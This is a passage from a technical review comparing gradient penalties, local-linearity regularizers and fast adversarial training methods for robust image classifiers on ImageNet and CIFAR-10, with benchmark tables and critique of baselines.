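To measure the effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced every ReLU with GELU or SiLU. This reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned the altered networks for three epochs to recover it, and fine-tuned the ReLU version in the same way. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or PGD-3. They froze the batch normalisation statistics throughout so that changes in them would not confound the comparison.

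| Activation function | Penalty: clean (%) | Penalty: AutoAttack (%) | PGD-3: clean (%) | PGD-3: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty and by 1 point with PGD-3. The ReLU network trained with the penalty also lost most of its clean accuracy, so its training had failed rather than traded clean accuracy for robustness.

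With either smooth function, the penalised ResNet-50 reached 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training, the same share as Swin-B. This suggests that the penalty can be competitive without a transformer.

The test is less conclusive about ReLU itself. All three penalised networks used the same penalty weight and the PGD recipe's learning rate, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had halved for the penalty on Swin-B. A lower rate or a weaker penalty might have kept the ReLU network from collapsing. A finite-difference penalty did give Finlay and Oberman's ResNet-50 some robustness to small attacks on ImageNet, and the network kept most of its clean accuracy.

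Finite differences may avoid part of the problem, because a unit that switches on between the two points being compared affects the weight update. This could help explain why Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 models were over 20 points more robust when trained with a finite-difference penalty than with an exact one.

### Keeping the start of training stable

Smooth activations were not enough. Training still collapsed on smooth networks when the initial learning rate was too high. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that it also collapsed with a non-adaptive optimiser, at least when the penalty was strong enough to rival PGD training.

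The initial gradient in an ordinary Swin-B has an average ℓ1 norm of about 3,900, so the penalty term at full weight would start at 70 or more, compared with around 1 for the ordinary loss, and would shrink enormously during training. Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so a learning rate that suits the later stages would be far too high at first. AdamW divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which keeps step sizes steadier. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also phased in the penalty over the first five epochs.

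Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, about 60 times lower than their peak rate but still higher than the PGD recipe's starting rate, so a low starting rate gives the penalty no special advantage over PGD training. It may help explain why earlier penalties did poorly, as they suggest.

### Is smoothness what matters in adversarial training too?

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the jump in ReLU's slope also interferes with adversarial training. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a single-step attack, keeping ReLU in the forward pass but using the slope of a smooth function in the backward pass. Robust accuracy under PGD-200 at ε = 4/255 rose from 33.0% to 36.9%. The network itself still used ReLU, so the better gradients must have caused the gain.

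Using SiLU in both the forward and backward passes raised robust accuracy by 9.3 points to 42.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.7%. In the later ResNet-50 test, the robustness gain for PGD-3 training was 1.8 points. The two studies used different training recipes and test attacks, but the number of attack steps in training probably matters too, since Xie and colleagues found that a second step recovered some of what ReLU had lost. The statement by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues that smoothness matters more than 20 times as much for the penalty therefore applies to their PGD-3 baseline. Measured against the gain in single-step training, the ratio would be about 2.5.

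A more recent study complicates the idea that smoother is better. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, used activation functions whose sharpest bend they could adjust. One of them is

s(z) = z/(1 + e^(−αz))

The activation function's second derivative peaks at α/2 when z = 0. Setting α = 1 gives SiLU, also known as Swish, and the function approaches ReLU as α grows. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three kinds of adversarial training, including TRADES, had the highest robust accuracy when the peak value was between 4 and 10. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

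| Activation function | Peak second derivative | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23 | 51.37 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88 | 51.69 |
| Swish (SiLU) | 0.50 | 82.53 | 48.08 |
| Adjustable function, α = 14 | 7.00 | 87.24 | 54.79 |

SiLU was 3.3 points less robust than ReLU here, although it was the best of the three functions on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues argue that a bend that is too gentle makes the network too close to linear to learn well, while one that is too sharp makes the loss more sensitive to changes in the weights. They trained each network only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the pattern recurred across two architectures and all three training methods.

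*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) also compared eleven activation functions in adversarial training and found ReLU the best overall, although CELU, a smooth alternative, beat it when PGD used many steps.

Neither study tested a gradient penalty, which may work best with a gentler curve in the activation function than adversarial training does. When an activation function's slope rises from 0 to 1, the area under its second derivative is always 1, so raising the peak of the second derivative from 0.5 to 7 makes the curved region 14 times narrower. Fewer units would then have inputs in that region, and the penalty gets information about how a unit's slope changes with its input only from those units. An experiment that varied α under a gradient penalty would test whether a gentler curve works better.

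### Robustness from the direction of the gradient

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also noticed that the gradients of robust networks concentrate on the edges in an image. They trained a Swin-B to align the gradient of a likely class's score with a map of the image's edges, without penalising the gradient's size. It scored 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, with 76.80% clean accuracy. JARN, which used a similar idea on CIFAR-10, had fallen to 0.26%. The Swin-B's training did not converge when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues aligned the gradient of the loss instead. When they aligned only the gradient's absolute values, the network satisfied the objective with gradients that flipped sign from pixel to pixel, and it gained no robustness.

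### How far does the result extend?

The pretrained start probably did not weaken the PGD baseline. Liu and colleagues trained Swin-B with PGD from scratch and from two kinds of pretrained network, and tested all three with AutoAttack on 1,000 images. The network trained from scratch scored 57.3%, and the pretrained networks scored 57.4% and 55.9%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues cite this work to justify starting from a pretrained network, but it covers only adversarial training. They did not train Swin-B from scratch with the penalty, so the penalty may depend more on a good starting point than PGD training does.

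The training recipe also had a large effect. In Liu and colleagues' tests, image alterations, softened labels and weight averaging together raised a smaller PGD-trained Swin Transformer from 48.7% to 55.6%, and mixup alone contributed 5.2 points. Both gains are larger than the 4.54-point gap between the penalty and PGD-3. The comparison was fair because both methods used the same recipe, but the penalty's 51.58% depends heavily on techniques that the early penalty papers did not have.

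PGD-3 is a fairly short attack to train with, and more steps might widen the gap, though they would also increase the penalty's compute advantage. All the robustness tests used ℓ∞ attacks, so the results don't show how the penalised Swin-B would do against ℓ2 attacks. None of the scores includes a spread over repeated runs. A gap of 4.54 points is unlikely to be chance, but the ResNet-50 gaps of 2.6 and 2.8 points are less certain.

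On CIFAR-10, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a variant of ResNet-18 for 300 epochs. At ε = 8/255, the penalty scored 39.60% under AutoAttack with 77.74% clean accuracy, and PGD-3 training scored 42.05% with 69.81%. The penalty trailed by only 2.45 points under AutoAttack, but the baseline was weak. Yu and colleagues used a stronger form of adversarial training, and their ordinary ReLU ResNet-18 was 9 points more robust than this baseline and 15 points more accurate on clean images. The baseline is also labeled with a training ε of 4, half the test value, though the label may be left over from the ImageNet experiments. The CIFAR-10 result therefore supports the claim that penalties can produce real robustness on another dataset, but it is weak evidence of how far they trail a well-tuned baseline.

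No independent group appears to have repeated the ImageNet comparison in 2025 or 2026. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained with gradient penalties in 2026, but their aim was to stabilise attribution maps. The evidence that a penalty can nearly match PGD training at this scale still comes from one group, which tested one transformer and one ResNet.

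## Does combining a penalty with adversarial training beat either alone?

Adding a penalty to adversarial training might make up for a shorter attack, stop single-step training from suddenly losing robustness, or raise the final accuracy of training that already uses a strong attack. There is good evidence that penalties can prevent the sudden loss of robustness when ε is large. The evidence for the other two uses is weaker, mostly because the adversarial baselines were poorly tuned or used more attack steps than they needed.

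### Local-linearity regularization

Qin and colleagues first examined what goes wrong when PGD training uses too few attack steps, training a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Robust accuracy under a strong attack was 0% with one or two steps, 45.91% with four and 46.14% with sixteen. In the networks trained with one or two steps, the loss around each image had become so uneven that a short attack could not find the remaining adversarial images.

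They measure this unevenness with the linearity gap, the difference between the true loss at a changed image and the loss predicted from the slope at the original image:

g(δ) = |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇ₓL(x)|

Suppose the loss is 0.5 at the image x, and the slope there implies a rise of 0.3 at x + δ, giving an estimate of 0.8. If the actual loss at x + δ is 1.2, the gap is 0.4. The largest gap within ε, written γ, was on the order of 10 after training with one or two attack steps and 0.1 after training with four or more.

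Controlling γ limits the damage an attack can do, because the loss at x + δ can never exceed L(x) + |δᵀ∇ₓL(x)| + γ. Local-linearity regularization therefore trains on

L(x) + λ · γ + μ · |δ*ᵀ∇ₓL(x)|

where δ* is the change that gives the largest gap. One update works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the image.
2. Take a few gradient steps that increase the gap, pulling the point back whenever it strays beyond ε.
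3. At the resulting δ*, compute the gap and the change in loss that the slope predicts.
4. Add both to the ordinary loss on the clean image and update the weights.

The method never trains the network directly on attacked images with their labels, but it still needs an inner search like PGD's. It also needs double backpropagation, because both penalty terms contain the input gradient. Qin and colleagues used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because their method assumes a smooth loss.

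They also show that, under some approximations, a small γ keeps the slope term small, so penalising γ alone should be enough. In practice, penalising the slope term as well raised robust accuracy from 49.38% to 51.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.30% to 47.00% on ImageNet.

The main CIFAR-10 comparison uses the same WideResNet-40-8 architecture with softplus activations for every method and tests at a perturbation size of 8/255. The untargeted attack searches for a perturbation that raises the score of the strongest wrong class above that of the correct class. The multi-targeted attack runs a separate search for each wrong class.

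| Training method | Clean (%) | Untargeted attack (%) | Multi-targeted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.27 | 55.26 | 49.79 |
| TRADES | 88.11 | 51.65 | 50.53 |
| CURE | 84.45 | 47.69 | 45.51 |
| Local-linearity regularization | 86.28 | 54.95 | 52.81 |

PGD training was slightly ahead under the weaker attack and 3 points behind under the stronger one. The regularized network's score is reliable, since the network later got 52.84% under AutoAttack. However, Qin and colleagues did not use a shorter attack to train the CIFAR-10 networks; they used 10 inner steps for a WideResNet-28-8 and 15 for the WideResNet-40-8.

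The compute saving came on ImageNet, where the regularized ResNet-152 took 7 hours to train on 128 TPU cores and the PGD-trained network took 36. The regularized network, trained with two inner steps, reached 72.70% clean accuracy and 47.00% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 69.20% and 39.70% for PGD training with 30 steps. These scores come from 1,000 images and the untargeted attack only, because the stronger multi-targeted attack would have taken days. The multi-targeted attack favoured the regularized network on CIFAR-10, so it probably would not have removed the lead on ImageNet.

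### How much of the speed-up came from the penalty?

Counted the same way as the other methods, local-linearity regularization with K inner steps takes about 2K + 7 passes: 2K for the search, 5 for a penalty on the clean image's gradient, and 2 for the loss at the final point. Two steps therefore take 11 passes, compared with 62 for PGD-30. This predicts a speed-up of 5.6 times, close to the measured 5.1.

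But PGD training rarely needs 30 steps. In Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, going from 4 steps to 16 added only 0.23 points. PGD-3 takes 8 passes, fewer than the regularized method, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used it to train a robust Swin-B on ImageNet at the same ε. Shortening the attack could therefore have achieved most of the fivefold saving without adding a penalty.

The best evidence that the penalty makes short searches workable is a CIFAR-10 test in which both methods used two inner steps. PGD-2 training had 0% robust accuracy, while a network trained to reduce only the linearity gap had 44.50% robust accuracy and 90.46% clean accuracy. With one inner step, the penalty gave 1.60% robust accuracy.

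The PGD-2 failure was avoidable, even without a penalty. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, with PGD-2 and got 48.43% robust accuracy. They credit a short schedule in which the learning rate rises and then falls, attack steps of ε/2, and the use of the gradient's sign where Qin and colleagues had used the Adam optimiser. The two scores come from different attacks, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that to account for only about 1 point. However, their network's clean accuracy was 82.15%, 8 points below that of the regularized network.

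### Why single-step training collapses

Single-step adversarial training takes only 4 passes per update, but it can suddenly fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only the one-step attack. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255, its test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while its test accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

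FGSM's single step reliably finds the worst-case perturbation only when the gradient is constant throughout the allowed region. Training lowers the loss at the point this step reaches, which can happen if the loss surface becomes curved so that the gradient at the original image points in a direction that doesn't cause an error.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked this with the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The average cosine dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

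The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, where the cause was easier to see. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. A small random change to the image switched on many of its ReLU units, which changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, no individual filters could be identified as the cause.

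An earlier remedy was to add random noise to the image before the FGSM step. In their tests, it worked up to ε = 9/255 and failed completely at 10/255. At ε = 8/255, the typical total change with a random start is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. The two methods also scored almost the same, 45.60% with random starts and 45.35% with the plain 7/255 step, when they stopped both runs before any collapse. The random start therefore seems to help by keeping the attack closer to the image, where the loss is more nearly linear, but it does not keep the loss linear further out.

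### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on the cosine itself:

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)))

Here η is a random change of up to ε in each input value, so the penalty needs no inner search. It depends only on the directions of the two gradients. If the gradients are (2, 1) and (4, 2), the penalty is zero, although the loss is twice as steep at the second point. A gradient penalty would grow with both slopes, and CURE would penalise the difference between them.

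They also added an ordinary ℓ2 gradient penalty and a CURE penalty to FGSM training, to see whether these would prevent the collapse too. The table gives averages over five runs on CIFAR-10, without early stopping. Robust accuracy is measured on 1,000 images under PGD-50 with ten restarts, at the same ε as in training.

| Training method | Clean, ε = 8/255 (%) | Robust, ε = 8/255 (%) | Clean, ε = 16/255 (%) | Robust, ε = 16/255 (%) |
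|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16 | 0.02 | 73.76 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32 | 45.10 | 72.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with gradient penalty | 77.47 | 46.69 | 56.44 | 13.64 |
| FGSM with CURE | 80.20 | 47.25 | 62.39 | 25.38 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00 | 47.58 | 58.46 | 28.88 |
| PGD-2 | 82.15 | 48.43 | 68.65 | 9.92 |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 81.16 | 47.76 | 61.38 | 29.80 |
| PGD-10 | 81.88 | 50.04 | 60.28 | 33.24 |

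At ε = 8/255, the usual setting for CIFAR-10, adding the GradAlign penalty kept FGSM training from failing, but adding a second attack step instead (PGD-2) gave slightly better robustness. PGD-2 was also faster. It takes 6 forward and backward passes per update, 1.5 times as many as FGSM, whereas training with GradAlign took about 3 times as long as plain FGSM because it needs double backpropagation.

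GradAlign was much more useful at 16/255. PGD-2 collapsed in some runs, and its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points. Both methods with GradAlign were stable, with standard deviations below 1 point, but they still trailed PGD-10 by 3 to 4 points.

Adding GradAlign to PGD-2 at 8/255, where PGD-2 had not collapsed, brought no gain. On ImageNet, FGSM training of a ResNet-50 did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255 even without GradAlign, and adding it at 4/255 left robust accuracy almost unchanged (30.6% without, 30.5% with). GradAlign seems to prevent collapse but not to improve robustness when training is already stable.

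At 8/255, the gradient penalty, CURE and GradAlign all kept FGSM training from collapsing and ended within a point of each other. At 16/255, the gradient penalty became unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11 points. CURE was stable, with robust accuracy 3.5 points lower than GradAlign's and clean accuracy 3.9 points higher. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign did better because it ignores the size of the gradient. That makes sense, because the collapse is a change in the gradient's direction, which a penalty on size can prevent only by flattening the whole loss.

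GradAlign's weight was chosen using the test set, so its scores may be slightly too high. However, the AutoAttack results showed no sign of gradient masking. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, robust accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points for both methods, to 44.54% for FGSM with GradAlign and 42.80% for FGSM with a random start.

Other work has used local linearity for the same purpose. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines a penalty on the linearity gap with a scaled attack step. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) studies a simple network and argues that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary to prevent it.

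### ELLE: a linearity penalty without double backpropagation

GradAlign compares gradients, so it needs double backpropagation. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid this by comparing losses instead. Their method, ELLE, picks two random points within ε of the image, xₐ and x_b, and a third point on the line between them:

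x_c = (1 − α) · xₐ + α · x_b

with α drawn at random between 0 and 1. ELLE penalises the squared linearity error, the measure that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used on their ImageNet networks:

λ · (L(x_c) − (1 − α) · L(xₐ) − α · L(x_b))²

If the losses at the two ends are 1.50 and 1.70, a straight line would give 1.60 at the midpoint. If the actual loss there is 1.61, the error is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001. With λ = 5,000, a value used for ELLE on CIFAR-10, the penalty is 0.5. For a smooth network and small ε, the error is roughly α(1 − α)/2 times the second derivative of the loss along the line from xₐ to x_b. ELLE therefore penalizes curvature in random directions.

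A variant called ELLE-A applies the penalty only when it seems necessary. The penalty's weight starts at zero, jumps to a maximum whenever the error is more than two standard deviations above its past average, and then decays.

In 30-epoch CIFAR-10 runs on an A100 GPU, training took 5.06 minutes with FGSM, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign. ELLE's 24% overhead over FGSM is surprisingly small, given that it needs 10 passes instead of 4, adding a forward and a backward pass at each of three extra points. The GPU can process the three points together, so ELLE may have used capacity that FGSM left idle. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also describe the times as similar on a larger WideResNet, but the overhead could grow on hardware that is already fully used. The extra points also need more memory.

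One study compared several linearity penalties in single-step training, measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack and averaging over three runs. Its version of local-linearity regularization uses a random point instead of running the inner search, so the study does not test Qin and colleagues' full method.

| Training method | Clean, ε = 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 (%) | Clean, ε = 16/255 (%) | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 (%) |
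|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-linearity penalty, random point | 75.02 | 42.18 | 42.81 | 16.92 |
| CURE | 77.74 | 43.60 | 52.49 | 18.25 |
| GradAlign | 80.50 | 44.66 | 44.35 | 17.46 |
| ELLE | 80.13 | 42.78 | 59.73 | 18.28 |
| ELLE-A | 79.81 | 44.32 | 59.21 | 18.03 |
| PGD-10 | 79.11 | 46.95 | 59.64 | 24.77 |

ELLE-A matched GradAlign at 8/255 in well under half the time. At 16/255 the penalties were all similarly robust, but ELLE kept much more clean accuracy than GradAlign, whose clean accuracy varied by 15 points between runs. PGD-10 was about 2 points ahead of the best penalty at 8/255 and more than 6 points ahead at 16/255.

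N-FGSM, which has no penalty, did at least as well in this range. It adds random noise of up to 2ε to each input value before the attack step. It scored 44.81% at 8/255 and 20.59% at 16/255, and adding ELLE-A changed these scores by less than 0.3 points.

Adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM helped where N-FGSM alone was close to collapsing or had already collapsed. It raised the AutoAttack score from 21.18% to 26.35% on SVHN at 12/255, and from 3.31% to 12.22% on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 at 26/255.

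Long training also makes collapse more likely. After 200 epochs at 16/255, a WideResNet trained with N-FGSM scored 13.75% under PGD-20, compared with 18.82% for ELLE. At 8/255, N-FGSM scored higher, at 41.86% compared with 39.41% for ELLE. A penalty in single-step training can help protect against collapse, but it slightly lowers accuracy when training would have gone well anyway.

On ImageNet, adding the ELLE-A penalty to N-FGSM at ε = 2/255 lowered robust accuracy under PGD-50 from 44.54% to 42.20%. At ε = 8/255, it raised robust accuracy from 13.32% to 14.58% but lowered clean accuracy from 43.29% to 38.04%.

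Both penalties need some tuning. On CIFAR-10, ELLE still collapsed with λ at 100 or 1,000 and lost robustness at small ε with λ at 100,000. For GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that any weight from 0.25 to 4 worked well at 16/255. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried seven weights at 26/255, and all but one led to either collapse or a network that gives every image the same label.

Training with the ELLE penalty alone gave 5.07% robust accuracy under PGD-20 on SVHN at 12/255, and adding the FGSM attack raised it to 32.17%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large, at 27 points. Keeping the loss linear in random directions does not make it flat, and most of the robustness comes from the attack.

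### Can a penalty improve training that already uses a strong attack?

The best evidence for a gain from combining the two is Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, in which local-linearity regularization beat PGD training by 3.0 points and TRADES by 2.3 on the same network. The regularized training took more compute, about 37 passes with 15 inner steps compared with 22 for PGD-10. The lead over TRADES may also depend on Qin and colleagues' version of TRADES, since Zhang and colleagues' published network did slightly better than the regularized one under AutoAttack.

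In a robust network, changing an image along the gradient of a class's score tends to make the image look more like that class. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, train for this property directly. For every class, they penalise 1 minus the cosine similarity between the gradient of the class's score and a target direction.

Their best targets come from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. At each step, it estimates how to change a noisy image to make it more realistic. A version that is told the class estimates how to make the image a more realistic example of that class, such as a deer. Subtracting the first estimate from the second leaves the change that makes the image look more like a deer in particular.

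They tested this term on CIFAR-10, both alone and added to adversarial training. The scores below are under AutoAttack. The first three rows use ResNet-18, and the other two use WideResNet-34-10.

| Training method | Clean (%) | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 (%) | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment alone | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| ℓ2 PGD training | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| ℓ2 PGD training with gradient alignment | 85.54 | 61.73 | 23.52 |
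| ℓ∞ TRADES | 83.04 | 57.41 | 43.54 |
| ℓ∞ TRADES with gradient alignment | 84.59 | 62.66 | 45.78 |

Combining the penalty with PGD training beat either method alone against the ℓ2 attack used in training, but it was only 0.91 points better than PGD training and lost 1.25 points of clean accuracy. Adding the penalty helped more against the attack type that each network had not trained on, with gains of 3.89 points for PGD training and 5.25 for TRADES. This protection against unfamiliar attacks may be the more useful result.

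The 2.24-point gain for TRADES against ℓ∞ attacks is hard to interpret because the baseline was weak. It scored 43.54%, almost 10 points below Zhang and colleagues' network with the same architecture, and adding the extra term still left it more than 7 points behind. Gradient alignment may have made up for some weakness in the training recipe that better tuning would also have fixed.

The term could also require a lot of compute, because it compares a separate gradient for each class and then differentiates all of them with respect to the weights. An exact Jacobian penalty requires similar computation and takes about 32 passes for ten classes, compared with 24 for a full TRADES update. Training also needs a diffusion model to supply the targets. On CIFAR-100, Ganz and colleagues reduced the compute by using ten randomly chosen classes at each step.

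Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) report a much larger gain in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*. They add a Jacobian penalty and a gradient penalty that covers only the less important pixels. They train the network's gradients at noisy images to look like photographs, as in JARN, and treat pixels as less important where the resulting map falls below a threshold.

The reported results for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 are 90.1% clean accuracy and 53.7% under PGD-7 at 8/255, compared with 83.8% and 39.1% for adversarial training of the same network. Gaining 14.6 points in robust accuracy and 6.3 points in clean accuracy at once would be extraordinary, especially for a small network with at most 36 filters per layer.

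There are two reasons to doubt this result. In another comparison in the same paper, this network's PGD score is 57.6%, the same as its FGSM score in the first comparison, so one of the numbers may be a copying error. It is also unclear whether the method is a hybrid, because one set of results is labelled "with AT", for adversarial training, but the published algorithm adds only Gaussian noise to the images.

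The biggest problem is Liu and colleagues' test for masking. They report that accuracy stopped falling once ε reached 0.5, and they take this as a sign that the defence is sound. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image the same plain grey, and no classifier can do better than chance. If accuracy levels off above chance as ε grows, the attack is failing, which is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues list. Liu and colleagues did not report training times or run AutoAttack on these networks, and SOAR's collapse under AutoAttack shows how far a score like theirs can drop.

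## For the same compute, does a penalty beat cheap adversarial training?

Adversarial training with a single attack step takes 4 network passes per update, and an exact gradient penalty takes 5, so the penalty is a good use of compute only if it produces a more robust network. Few penalty papers include this single-step baseline. Most compare against PGD training with 3 to 10 attack steps, which takes more compute and so makes penalties look efficient.

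### Three cheap baselines

Free training repeats each batch m times and uses each backward pass to update both the attack and the weights. It carries the attack over from one repeat to the next and runs for fewer epochs to compensate for the repeats. Teymourian and colleagues used m = 8 for 10 epochs, which takes 160 passes per training image, the same number as 40 epochs of single-step training.

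FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS) adds noise of up to ε, takes a gradient step, and then clips the total change to ε. At ε = 8/255, the recommended step size is 10/255.

N-FGSM adds larger noise, of up to 2ε, then takes a step of ε without clipping the result. An input value can therefore move by up to 24 brightness levels during training, while the test attack moves it by at most 8.

### Penalties and single-step training under one recipe

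Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty fast training methods in one codebase. They used each method to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with the same optimiser, softened labels and no extra data. They averaged three runs and kept the checkpoint that did best under PGD-10 on held-out images.

| Training method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 (%) | Training time (s) | Peak memory (GB) |
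|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1,996 | 1.39 |
| Free | 75.20 | 44.34 | 1,979 | 1.40 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 | 1.39 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 | 1.39 |
| ELLE | 77.78 | 32.46 | 2,943 | 2.50 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 5,612 | 2.01 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 | 1.40 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 | 1.90 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 | 1.39 |

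GradAlign took 2.9 times as long as N-FGSM and scored 0.22 points higher, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. It took 80% as long as PGD training but was 2.5 points less robust. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset with larger images, GradAlign took longer than PGD training (35,944 seconds against 28,573) and scored lower (17.87% against 19.77%). N-FGSM reached 18.79% there in 8,163 seconds.

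On CIFAR-10, ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, so at least one run almost certainly collapsed. Its average under PGD-50 was still 47.19%, so the problem would have been easy to underestimate without AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, ELLE was stable and matched N-FGSM, but it took 2.4 times as long and used nearly twice the memory. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had measured an overhead of only 24% over FGSM on small images. The extra points that ELLE evaluates seem to add much more overhead once the GPU has no idle capacity.

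LIET and NuAT came within half a point of PGD training in well under half the time. LIET removes label information during training to prevent catastrophic overfitting. NuAT penalizes the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and the attacked image, much as TRADES does, so it needs no double backpropagation. But NuAT is unreliable, and its AutoAttack score on CIFAR-100 fell to 14.41%, compared with 24.86% for N-FGSM.

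The comparison depends heavily on which PGD baseline is used. Pan and Yao say that every method used weight averaging, but they list a plain PGD entry, which scored only 44.33%, beside the one with weight averaging. N-FGSM and GradAlign would both appear to beat the plain entry by more than 3 points, but the entry with weight averaging is the fairer baseline.

### SORA: using curvature to set the attack

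Teymourian and colleagues use information about curvature without penalising it. They started from the observation that networks that have collapsed during FGSM training can be more vulnerable to smaller attacks. One such network scored 91.33% under FGSM at 5/255 but only 38.17% at 3/255. It had learned to resist changes of roughly the size it saw in training but remained vulnerable to smaller ones.

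Their method, SORA, varies the length of the attack step and shortens it when the loss bends. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Add random noise of up to ε to the image and compute the loss gradient g there. Let p be the sign of g.
2. Move each input value in the direction p by a random amount between 0 and α*, the current maximum step.
3. Update the weights on the attacked image. Continue this backward pass one layer further, to the input, which gives the gradient g′ at the attacked image almost for free.
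4. Compute v = (p · g′)/‖g‖₁, the slope at the end of the step as a fraction of the slope at the start, and keep a running average of it.
5. Set the next maximum step to α* = 0.02/(1 − v), capped at 2ε.

If the loss is linear, v is 1 and the cap applies. At ε = 8/255, the cap allows steps of up to 16 brightness levels. The maximum step falls to 0.04, or about 10 levels, at v = 0.5 and to about 5 levels at v = 0. SORA still takes only 4 passes per update, because it reuses information from one batch on the next.

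The comparison below covers CIFAR-10 on two architectures and PathMNIST, a set of medical images of colon tissue, on the smaller architecture. Each score is the average of three runs at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | PreActResNet-18: clean (%) | PreActResNet-18: AutoAttack (%) | WideResNet-28-10: clean (%) | WideResNet-28-10: AutoAttack (%) | PathMNIST: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
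| Free | 77.53 | 42.23 | 80.62 | 44.28 | 31.62 |
| FGSM-RS | 82.61 | 42.48 | 84.12 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| N-FGSM | 79.05 | 43.95 | 82.54 | 45.26 | 1.90 |
| GradAlign | 82.40 | 42.49 | 85.72 | 43.63 | 0.77 |
| ELLE | 83.74 | 40.63 | 54.71 | 16.89 | 34.60 |
| SORA | 79.90 | 43.83 | 83.44 | 44.96 | 35.54 |
| PGD-2 | 83.78 | 42.30 | 87.27 | 42.69 | 40.84 |
| PGD-10 | 79.37 | 46.15 | 83.34 | 47.17 | 50.70 |
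| TRADES | 78.45 | 46.50 | 80.43 | 47.77 | 48.28 |

Teymourian and colleagues added GradAlign to FGSM-RS, so the difference between those two rows is the effect of the penalty. It made no difference on the PreActResNet-18. On the WideResNet, the penalty prevented a total collapse, but N-FGSM also prevented it, was 1.6 points more robust, and didn't need double backpropagation.

PathMNIST provides the strongest evidence for a penalty in this comparison. N-FGSM, FGSM-RS and GradAlign all scored below 2%, while always predicting the most common class would score 18.64%. ELLE reached 34.60%, close to SORA, but took about twice the training time and three times the memory. PGD-2, which takes 6 passes, beat both ELLE and SORA by more than 5 points, so a second attack step seems safer than a linearity penalty on a difficult dataset.

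Pass counts understate how long GradAlign takes. Teymourian and colleagues list it at three forward and two backward passes, which would make it only 25% slower than N-FGSM, but its measured time was nearly three times N-FGSM's. The pass count leaves out the extra work of differentiating through a gradient.

### Changing the norm of a single-step attack

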